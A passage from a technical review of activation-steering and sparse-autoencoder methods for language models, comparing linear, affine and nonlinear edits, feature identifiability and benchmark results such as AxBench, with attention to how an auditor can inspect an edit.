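The check would probably expose the false link between gender and verb number. "Woman" is singular, so copying its whole activation into a sentence about a man should leave the verb singular, and any large learned effect would stand out.

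Whole-state patching is harder to use as a reference for the carry task, where the swap should change one variable and keep the rest of the base problem. Copying the whole activation can also bring in the source's other digits. Whole-state patching is a natural reference only when the intended answer is the source's own answer.

A ratio of 1 or less doesn't prove that a direction is faithful either. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, the misleading direction has the same effect as copying the whole activation, so its ratio is 1. Conversely, their learned direction in GPT-2's main activation had a larger effect than copying the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), but other experiments led them to consider it faithful. The comparison limits how much of an effect an auditor can credit to the network, but the auditor still has to test the mechanism to find the route that produces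 the effect.

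## Nonlinear steering and what it gains

A steering edit has to change what a model writes and leave its other abilities intact. It doesn't have to match a hypothesis about how the model works, so the objection that flexible edits may not match one is weaker for steering. The main argument for flexible edits is that activations for some concepts lie on curves, and adding the same vector to every point on a curve can't move them all in the right direction.

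### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for such concepts. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Editing experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles for arithmetic with days and months.

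Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into either two statistically independent parts or two parts that are never active together. If latitude and longitude are independent, a position on a map splits into two ordinary directions. A circle doesn't split, because fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. Engels and colleagues point out that the circle still lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. It is nonlinear only in that describing it takes more than one direction.

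If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is nearest to Thursday. So adding a single vector can't move every day to the next one. Rotating the plane by 51.4 degrees does, and since a rotation is a linear map, an affine edit is enough.

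### Adding a difference of means

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard way to steer with one vector, starts from pairs of texts, one with the wanted behaviour and one without. In the formulation that *SteerCheck* (2026) gives, the edit is

g(h) = h + cv, with v = d̄/‖d̄‖ and d̄ = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two texts of pair i, and c sets the strength. The edit applies to every token after the prompt.

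Comparing different kinds of edits fairly requires a common measure of size. The length of the added vector is a poor measure because activations are much longer in some layers and models than in others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length. But methods that rotate an activation, or blend it with another version of itself, have no directly comparable setting.

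*SteerCheck* measures size by the change in the model's output on unrelated prompts, as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the edit. For a small change δ this is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where the matrix F, called the Fisher information, describes how fast the output changes in each direction. Suppose F has the value 4 along one axis and 0.04 along another. A change of length 0.2 then has a KL of 0.08 along the first axis and 0.0008 along the second. To reach a KL of 0.1, the two changes need lengths of 0.22 and 2.24.

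Spherical steering rotates an activation towards a concept without changing its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that adding a vector produces exactly the same edit if one tunes the vector's strength to give the same angle and rescales the result to the original length. When rotation outperforms plain addition, the advantage may therefore come from the choice of angle or length.

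### A low-rank affine edit

LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace representation finetuning, learns an affine edit that changes only a few directions:

g(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are perpendicular and have length 1. Rh gives the current coordinates of the activation h in the subspace they span, and the edit replaces them with Wh + b. This resembles the swap in distributed alignment search, except that the new values come from a learned function of h rather than a second run of the model. For activations with 4,096 entries and r = 4, the edit has 32,772 parameters, compared with almost 17 million for a general affine map.

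LoReFT trains on the model's outputs, whereas CAA only averages activations. Comparing the two therefore mixes up the effect of the objective with the effect of the function class. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, provide a better comparison, though on networks that play games and not on language models. They build a single vector from rewards:

v = average of (G − b₀) · ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

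Here π(a | o) is the probability of taking action a after observation o, G is the reward that followed, and b₀ is a baseline. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so v moves towards actions with above-average rewards.

They compared this vector with ReFT (the family of methods that includes LoReFT), LoRA (a low-rank change to the network's weights) and ordinary fine-tuning. They used all four methods to encourage the same rewarded behaviour and set each to the same target KL. In a gridworld with two routes to a goal, the aim was to make the network prefer the upper route, which it originally took 43% of the time. In chess, the aim was to find the right move in tactical puzzles, scored by the gain in that move's log-probability. The three chess networks imitate human players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. In simulated football, the aim was to make a team pass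 more often than its original 6.0 completed passes per match.

| Method | Numbers stored, gridworld | Upper route | Chess, 1100 | Chess, 1500 | Chess, 1900 | Passes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 32 | 80% | 0.425 | 0.403 | 0.418 | 29.8 |
| ReFT | 66 | 77% | 0.449 | 0.378 | 0.428 | 16.0 |
| LoRA | 76 | 75% | 0.445 | 0.378 | 0.414 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 484 | 83% | 0.444 | 0.382 | 0.412 | 4.8 |

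The richer methods did not consistently beat the single vector when the size of the edit was controlled. The football results varied widely between matches, and LoRA missed the target KL in some gridworld runs. Both activation edits in the table are affine, so the comparison is between a vector and a low-rank map and does not include a nonlinear edit.

### A gradient step on a nonlinear classifier

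K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced, calculates a new direction for each activation. The researchers first train an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units to recognise several styles from activations. To steer, they compute a loss from the MLP's raw scores and move the activation downhill:

L(h) = −(mean score of wanted styles) + (mean score of unwanted styles)

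g(h) = h − α∇L(h)

They can repeat the step with a shrinking α, so that the direction changes as the activation moves.

In the earlier example, where x is −1 or +1 in class A and −3 or +3 in class B, CAA changes nothing. An MLP can use the absolute value of x as its score for class B. The gradient of this score is +1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, so a step of size 2 along the gradient moves the values in class A to those in class B. The affine edit that matches covariances does the same, so the edit for this task must depend on the input but doesn't have to be nonlinear.

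Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on ToneBank, a dataset covering six conversational tones such as casual and empathetic, and DebateMix, which covers ten debating styles. They compared it with CAA on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They scored each method by how much it raised, on average, the probability that a separate classifier applied to the model's final layer gave to the target tones or styles.

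| Dataset and model | One style, CAA | One style, K-Steering | Three styles, CAA | Three styles, K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo 2 7B | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| ToneBank, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| ToneBank, Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| DebateMix, OLMo 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| DebateMix, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

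These results don't isolate the effect of nonlinearity. The researchers chose the layer separately for each method, and set the strength to the highest value at which a language model still judged the text coherent. The classifier that scores the results has the same design and training procedure as the classifiers K-Steering uses to compute its edits, though it was trained on different data. This may favour K-Steering, since an edit can raise such a classifier's score more than it changes the text. When a language model judged the text itself, on the combinations of styles where the classifier measured the largest differences, it preferred K-Steering in only 10 of 15 cases, some by margins as small as 0.01.

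The advantage also disappeared when Oozeer and colleagues steered every layer of the Llama model at once. Each method did better on two of the six pairs of debating styles, and they tied on the other two.

In the gridworld, Poupart and colleagues found that neither CAA nor K-Steering worked. The network took the upper route 41% of the time with CAA and 45% with K-Steering, compared with 43% without an edit. The vector built from rewards raised this to 82%. At the fork, the network has the same activation whichever way it is about to go, so CAA and a classifier have no difference to learn from. Differences appear only after the choice, and they reflect where the network went rather than what made it go there. Replacing the vector with a nonlinear classifier did not solve this problem, but changing the objective did. However, the reward-based vector also had the advantage of acting at two layers,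 while the other methods acted at one.

### Steering in a kernel's feature space

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, compared a kernel edit with a difference of means fitted to the same kind of contrast. Their method uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation among a kernel's features. If φ converts an activation into coordinates along these directions and ψ approximately converts them back, the edit is

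g(h) = ψ(φ(h) + αz) + [h − ψ(φ(h))]

where z points from one class's mean coordinates to the other's. The bracket restores whatever the conversion loses. The kernel is a polynomial of degree 2 or 3, so a straight step in the new coordinates becomes a curved one in activation space.

Experiments on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and on Phi-3.5-mini compared the kernel edit with a linear edit. On multiple-choice questions about self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the kernel edit had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. It raised the probability of the power-seeking answer in Llama by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the linear edit. On open-ended writing that should sound humorous, rude, excited or sad, the kernel edit scored higher in three comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. For rudeness,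 it scored 26.1 in Llama, compared with 85.7 for the linear edit, but 100 in Phi, compared with 61.0.

This comparison is more closely matched than the one for K-Steering, because both edits move activations towards a class mean at the same layer. But Raval and colleagues report the largest effect of each edit without making the edits the same size. In Phi, the linear edit moved the multiple-choice answers by less than 3 points on every behaviour, which could mean that the direction was wrong or the edit was too weak.

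### Movement along a fitted curve

In May 2026, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, proposed following the curve itself. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded activations at layer 28. They reduced these to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve, called a cubic spline, through the averages. If s(u) is the point on the curve at position u, the two ways to steer from one answer to another are

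straight path: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved path: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Both paths run from the first average to the second as t rises from 0 to 1, and the edit replaces the model's activation with the point on the path at t.

The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curved path, whereas probability jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight path. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up how far each path's outputs strayed from it. The table also shows how well distances between activations, measured along the activation curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the output curve.

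| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also searched backwards for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. In a network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill, the straight path produced a blurred car that then jumped to the destination, while the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill.

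This comparison uses the same layer, prompts and endpoints for both methods, so the shape of the path explains the difference. The shared endpoints also mean that both methods make the same edit at t = 1, so the curve doesn't help someone who only wants to change Monday into Friday. Its advantage is at the points in between, and the measure favours a path that passes through the averages for other days, where the model gives ordinary answers.

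### Between the days

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between two days mean anything to the model. They fitted the same type of curve in Llama 3.1 8B, but edited the activation of the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." For a sentence about day s, their edit is

g(h) = h + σ(u) − c_s

where σ(u) is a point on the curve and c_s is the average activation for that day. At layer 28, moving steadily along the curve changed the output fairly smoothly. At layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly in between. The same steps appeared at layer 2 with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

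Engels and colleagues suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, with "early morning" shifting a day towards the one before. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving activations up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance away from the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

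Activations didn't fill the gaps between days even when the prompt expressed uncertainty between two of them, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". They moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to one day's spoke. In ordinary web text, the activations also formed seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

These results fit seven separate states better than a continuous circle. The evidence from the steps is the weakest, because researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations. Days are also discrete, and a concept such as colour might behave differently. For weekdays, though, the curve seems to add little to a list of seven averages. When u is exactly at a day, Gupta and colleagues' edit reduces to adding the difference between two of those averages.

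### Weight changes with context-dependent effects

MetaSteer, which Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, introduced in September 2026, makes the change depend on the whole context. Strictly speaking, it edits weights and not activations. Attention uses four matrices: two produce the queries and keys that decide how much one token draws on another, and two determine what information passes between them. MetaSteer adds a low-rank term to each:

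W′ = W + λABᵀ

The added terms are fixed after training, but they can shift activations differently in different texts. Each attention score is the product of a query and a key, so changing both the query and key matrices changes the score by an amount that depends on both tokens.

Jafari and colleagues trained A and B once per model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses covering many concepts. The model receives the target concept with the instruction, which lets it handle concepts that weren't in the training data. On six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared MetaSteer with the best published method for each of three benchmarks. On AxBench, a general concept-steering benchmark, MetaSteer scored higher on all six models, by margins ranging from 0.65 on Llama 3.2 3B (1.62 against 0.97) to 0.06 on Qwen3 4B (1.59 against 1.53). On a test of answering in a chosen language,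 it also scored higher on all six, by 0.7 to 9.9 points out of 100. On a test of personality traits, it scored higher on three models and lower on three, with differences of 0.05 or less.

The best published method for AxBench is a prompt, which requires no training. MetaSteer differs from that prompt in objective, site, training data and function class, and its training data come from the same research project as the benchmark. Its scores therefore show that the whole method works well, but not how much its nonlinearity contributes.

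In a separate analysis of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer's average change to the activations with the CAA vector. The two were more similar for broad changes, such as language or output format, than for concepts such as how to frame an argument. Even where they were less similar, another fixed vector might work as well as MetaSteer.

### What an auditor can inspect

The methods differ in how much an auditor can learn from the form of the edit before running it.

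| Edit | What changes from input to input | Where the change can point |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Nothing | One direction |
| LoReFT | The amount along each direction | The r rows of R |
| K-Steering | Amount and direction | At most 256 dimensions |
| Gupta and colleagues' curve | The starting day | At most six dimensions |
| MetaSteer | Amount and direction, depending on the whole context | r dimensions per matrix at first, then no fixed limit |

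By the chain rule, every K-Steering gradient passes back through the MLP's first weight matrix, which has 256 rows, so every step is a combination of those rows and the steps span at most 256 dimensions. Each point on the curve is a weighted sum of the seven averages, with weights that add up to 1, so the differences between points span at most six dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues' version replaces the activation, so every input ends at the same point, although the change differs for each input.

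For an edit without a readable form, an auditor can still compute the displacement δᵢ = g(hᵢ) − hᵢ for each activation in a test set and report three properties:

- Size: the distribution of ‖δᵢ‖/‖hᵢ‖, together with the KL on unrelated prompts.
- Spread: ‖mean of δᵢ‖² divided by the mean of ‖δᵢ‖². This is 1 if every displacement is the same and 0 if they cancel out.
- Effective rank: (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the average of δᵢδᵢᵀ. This is 1 if all displacements lie on one line and 2 if they fill two directions equally.

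In the example with classes A and B, the gradient step gives displacements of −2 and +2. The spread score is 0, so no fixed vector can replace the edit, but the rank is 1. An auditor can also fit an affine map that predicts δᵢ from hᵢ and test it on new activations. Here the map δ = 2x fits perfectly, so on these data the auditor could replace the MLP with a multiplication. These results apply only to the test set, and a nonlinear edit may behave differently on other inputs.

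Raval and colleagues report some of these properties for their kernel edit. On the corrigibility data in Llama, the displacements varied widely in length and fell into several clusters of directions, some far from the difference of means. They also measured the rank correlation between an activation's distance from its target and how far the edit moved it. This was 0.54 for self-awareness and 0.43 for power-seeking, but about 0 for humour and −0.42 for corrigibility. The linear edit worked better than the kernel edit in Llama on both humour and corrigibility. A low or negative correlation may therefore be a sign that the kernel edit will do worse, though eight behaviours are too few to rely on.

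A simple formula doesn't guarantee an easy audit. With r = 1, and with r and w as the single rows of R and W, LoReFT becomes

g(h) = h + r[(w − r)·h + b]

The edit measures the activation along w − r and changes it along r. It could therefore contain a false link, like the one between gender and verb number, if the training objective only rewards the effect on the output.

A curve can be fitted to ordinary activations without using the effect of any edit. Each point that fixes its shape is an average over real inputs with a known label, and a single coordinate describes every position on it. An auditor can move along the curve and check which real texts produce nearby activations. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the constraint of fitting to ordinary activations could also help rule out the unrestricted alignment maps that fit any algorithm to any network.

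Gupta and colleagues' study is in effect such an audit. It found that the curve was well supported at the seven days and poorly supported between them. This would be much harder to establish for an affine edit with thousands of trained numbers and no labelled positions. However, the method requires a concept whose values have a known arrangement. Wurgaft and colleagues tested mainly concepts that appear directly in the model's answer, and left traits such as sycophancy, for which nobody knows the right curve, to later work.

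## Edits made through sparse autoencoder features

Researchers could audit the curve for weekdays because they knew in advance which concept to look for and how its values were arranged. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require that knowledge. It learns thousands of dictionary vectors from unlabelled activations, and researchers name the vectors afterwards. The names make an edit easy to read, but they may be wrong, and the vectors may not match anything the network uses.

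### Training

In symbols, an SAE computes the strengths z of its dictionary vectors and rebuilds the activation as ĥ:

z = σ(Wh + b), ĥ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + b′

Here σ sets small or negative values to zero. The dictionary usually contains several times as many vectors as the activation has entries. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the average over a large body of text of

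‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises explanations that use many vectors. Counting the active vectors would measure sparsity more directly, but a small change in a strength usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count provides no useful gradient for training. Each dictionary vector must have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double every vector, which would halve the penalty without reducing the number of active vectors.

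The penalty also makes strengths too small. If an activation contains a single feature with a true strength of 2, the SAE minimises (2 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 2 − λ/2, or 1.8 when λ = 0.4. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE leaves any strength above a learned threshold unchanged.

### From strengths to an edit

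Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual way to edit an activation. They compute the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, set the chosen strengths to new values, rebuild the activation and add e back. Everything that the edit leaves alone cancels out. The result has the same form as copying strengths from a donor activation, with chosen values zⱼ′ in place of the donor's:

g(h) = h + Σ (zⱼ′ − zⱼ) dⱼ, summed over the chosen features

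For each token, a researcher can record the change in a few lines, such as "apology: 3.2 → 0". Anyone with the dictionary can reproduce the change exactly from that record. They don't need to understand the encoder, because its nonlinearity affects only the original feature strengths, which the record contains.

The record covers only the change at the edited layer, and later layers respond to that change nonlinearly.

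Adding the error back can also leave part of the targeted feature in the activation. In the shrinkage example, deleting the feature removes only 1.8 of its true strength of 2, because the error contains the remaining 0.2.

Some methods called SAE steering make a different edit. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pass on the rebuilt activation without adding the error back, so their edit also changes h in directions that no listed feature covers. Other methods add a fixed multiple of a dictionary vector. This edit doesn't need the encoder while the model runs, and it belongs to the same class as adding a difference of means.

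### A two-feature example

Take the dictionary vectors d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation made of 2 times the first plus 1 times the second:

h = 2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Deleting the first feature gives (0.6, 0.8). A linear readout along (1, 0) falls from 2.6 to 0.6, not to zero, because the second dictionary vector also points partly in that direction.

Deleting a feature therefore doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, which requires equal average activations with and without the concept. Suppose the first feature represents the concept, and the second is active at strength 1 in half of the examples with the concept and a tenth of those without it. After the deletion, the two averages are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.06, 0.08), and a linear classifier can use the difference to detect the concept. The averages would be equal if the second feature were equally common in both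 groups, but SAE training doesn't ensure this.

Projecting out the direction (1, 0) would give (0, 0.8) and a reading of zero, but it would also remove part of the second feature. If both features are real and the second represents something else, deleting only the first feature has better edit selectivity.

### Conditions for recovering true features

The example assumed that the strengths 2 and 1 were the right description. If the dictionary also contains d₃ = (0, 1), then 2.6 times d₁ plus 0.8 times d₃ gives the same activation, also with two active features. Deleting d₁ would then leave (0, 0.8) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so we can't use reconstruction accuracy to decide which edit is right.

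Researchers call a method identifiable if enough data would lead it to a unique answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the vectors. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 give conditions under which a method is identifiable.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that every activation is a sparse, nonnegative mixture of true feature vectors. They train an SAE by adjusting each unit's bias to control how often it is active, and prove that under further conditions on the data this recovers all the true features, even when features outnumber the activation's entries. Their experiments on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters used a modified version of the algorithm. Nobody has shown that activations in real models follow the assumed mixture. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 analysis of the standard training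 loss, proves full recovery and uniqueness only under extreme sparsity, when almost no activation contains more than one feature.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, changed what the SAE reconstructs. Their sparse shift autoencoder receives the difference between the activations for two texts. Two descriptions of spectacles might differ in colour and material but not in shape, so the difference involves fewer concepts than either description. Their theorem assumes that:

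1. Activations are a linear function of the underlying concepts.
2. The vectors for the concepts that vary between paired texts are linearly independent.
3. The observed changes in concepts span every direction in the space of varying concepts.
4. For any two varying concepts, some pairs of texts change one without the other, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

If training also finds the best possible solution, with the sparsity limit set to the true average number of changed concepts, the learned vectors equal the true concept vectors up to order and scale. Adding one of them to an activation then changes exactly one concept.

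The second assumption limits the number of varying concepts to the number of entries in the activation, but standard SAEs are meant for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) raises the same objection to a linear identifiability theorem that assumes equal numbers of features and dimensions. In practice, Joshi and colleagues had to replace the count of changed concepts with a sum of absolute values, and they didn't know the true number of concepts in natural text.

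They measured recovery by how well the learned features correlated with concept labels, where 1 is perfect. On artificial data with correlated concepts, built to resemble their assumptions, their method scored 0.905, compared with 0.576 for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. On a dataset about refusing requests, their method scored 0.623 and Gemma Scope scored 0.612, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. A linear probe trained on the labels scored 0.900 on the same dataset.

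### Agreement between training runs

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether two SAEs trained separately on the same data learn the same features. Agreement wouldn't prove that the features are the network's own, but disagreement would mean that at least one SAE is wrong.

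They first prove that a shared dictionary isn't enough. Some dictionaries allow two encoders to achieve equal accuracy while activating different features, as in the example with d₃. They then prove that two SAEs nearly agree on both dictionary and strengths if reconstruction error is low on almost every activation, features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the dictionary satisfies

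(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Σ zⱼdⱼ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ. This must hold for every set of strengths z that uses only features active in either of two observed activations. The dictionary with d₃ fails. Three vectors in a plane always have some combination that adds up to zero, so the middle term can be zero when z is not.

Real SAEs are far from this ideal. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 dictionary vectors, of which 40 could be active at once. After they matched the two dictionaries, the sets of active features overlapped by 0.398 of their union, or roughly 23 features out of 40. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.631. Training the dictionary to satisfy the inequality then lowered it to 0.526, although the same step helped in an image model. A more powerful encoder gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data but an overlap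 of 0.375 on Pythia, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error.

Two SAEs can produce different lists of features for the same activation, so the record of an edit that an auditor reads is exact only relative to one SAE's dictionary.

### What the dictionary misses

On Pythia, the standard TopK SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, so it failed to explain about a sixth of their squared length. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the activation, probably because the error contains linear features that the SAE has not yet learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found substantial linear structure in the error that Gemma Scope SAEs leave on clinical text. SAEs trained specifically on such text left a smaller error with less linear structure. An edit that adds the error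 back preserves this structure, so it leaves concepts missing from the dictionary unchanged.

An SAE can also spread a concept over several dictionary vectors. In feature splitting, the SAE replaces a general feature with narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. Someone who wants to remove the concept of punctuation has to find all of these features.

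Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a vector p and "snake" by a perpendicular vector c, both of length 1, so that its activation for "snake" is p + c. An SAE with separate features for p and c must activate both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a unit vector halfway between p and c can activate that one feature at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second. The "starts with S" feature then activates for most words that start with S but not for "snake".

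Deleting that feature would change nothing in a sentence about a snake. The record would correctly show a strength of 0 before and after, and the network could still read the first letter.

Researchers usually test for absorption with first letters, because they already know which letter each word starts with. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, they look for words where a linear probe recognises the letter but the SAE's main features for that letter are inactive. They count the word as absorbed if another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe. To test for splitting, *Tree SAE* (2026) checks whether adding a second feature clearly improves detection of the letter.

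*C²R* (2026) traces feature splitting and absorption to the training loss, which rewards the sparsest description of each activation separately, even when that means describing the same concept differently in different texts. Adding a term that rewards consistent choices across examples reduced both problems without making reconstruction worse. The SAE's function class stayed the same, so here too the training objective determined how far an edit could be trusted.

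### Side effects of changing one feature

Adding a dictionary vector at one layer also changes features at later layers. For a small edit of strength α, the change in a later feature is approximately α times the dot product of the dictionary vector with that feature's gradient. A vector therefore changes many later features if it has a large dot product with many of their gradients.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured the effects of steering 300 features in each of four language models. The paper measured stability, or how consistently the same edit pushed the output in one direction across different texts, and collateral spread, or how many later features moved noticeably relative to the size of the effect on the output. Statistics available before any edit, such as how crowded the dictionary is around a feature's vector, partly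 predicted both. Choosing features by these predictions improved both measures in GPT-2, but only stability in Pythia and only collateral spread in Llama 3.1 8B. No single statistic was the best predictor in every model, so an auditor can use these predictions to choose candidate features but still has to test the edit itself.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used the dictionary's geometry to predict how strongly one must push a feature to get a fixed effect, with similarly mixed success. The best rank correlation was 0.546 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, geometry predicted whether a feature would respond at all but not how strongly it had to be pushed.

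Stronger edits can cause disproportionate damage. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that doubling an edit's strength multiplied a measure of lost fluency by 4.34 for a TopK SAE. Side effects grew roughly in proportion to strength for the paper's own SAE, which restricts features to directions that matter for the model's predictions.

The intended effect can also be small. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026) tested single-feature edits on multiple-choice questions. Edits to selected features moved the model's preference between answers by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.146 for random active features, but not consistently in the right direction. They corrected only 0.189% of the runs that had started with a wrong answer.

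According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some dictionary vector is similar enough to the feature's known direction, ignoring the sign. The paper's audit found features that passed this test but had no causal effect. A feature that does change the output could still be a parasite feature of the kind Sutter and colleagues found in linear swaps, because an SAE also uses one vector to read a feature and another to write it.

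### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential test of SAE steering. Its concepts come from Gemma Scope's feature labels, with 500 labels for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. Another language model wrote examples with and without each concept. The benchmark tests how well each method detects the concept in new text and how well it makes the model write about that concept.

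A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUROC values for methods that read activations.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
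| Prompt asking for the concept | – | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (low-rank affine edit) | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned rank-one edit) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The last five methods all steer by adding a multiple of one vector and differ in how they choose it, so the function class can't explain the differences in their scores. ReFT-r1 trains the vector both to detect the concept and to make text containing the concept more likely. Another method, which trained its vector on the output alone, scored only 0.026.

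Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor performance partly to their automatically generated labels, which often described single words instead of broader ideas. Wrong labels hurt SAEs in particular on this benchmark, because the other methods learn from fresh examples of what the label describes, while the SAE has to use the vector that carries the wrong label. But labels can't be the whole explanation, because choosing features with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering.

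### Better feature selection

Arad and colleagues distinguished input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular words. One feature in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". When they increased its activation, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A label based on the texts that activate a feature can therefore be correct without predicting what an edit will do.

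To find output features, they calculated which words each dictionary vector most directly promotes. They then turned each feature up on a neutral prompt and measured how likely one of those words became. They used this measurement, the output score, to filter the features in AxBench. The table gives steering scores for the larger Gemma model, and its first four rows come from the original benchmark.

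| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the strictest filter, SAEs came close to ReFT-r1 at layer 20 and outperformed it at layer 31, but about three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge may explain that part of the improvement. They did not rerun the other methods, which might also have improved.

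The filter also removes concepts from the test. A threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of the features in a separate sample. The filtered SAE scores therefore average over the concepts that SAEs handle best, while the scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. This supports the claim that some SAE features steer well and that researchers can find them with little computation, but it is weaker evidence that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept someone needs to control.

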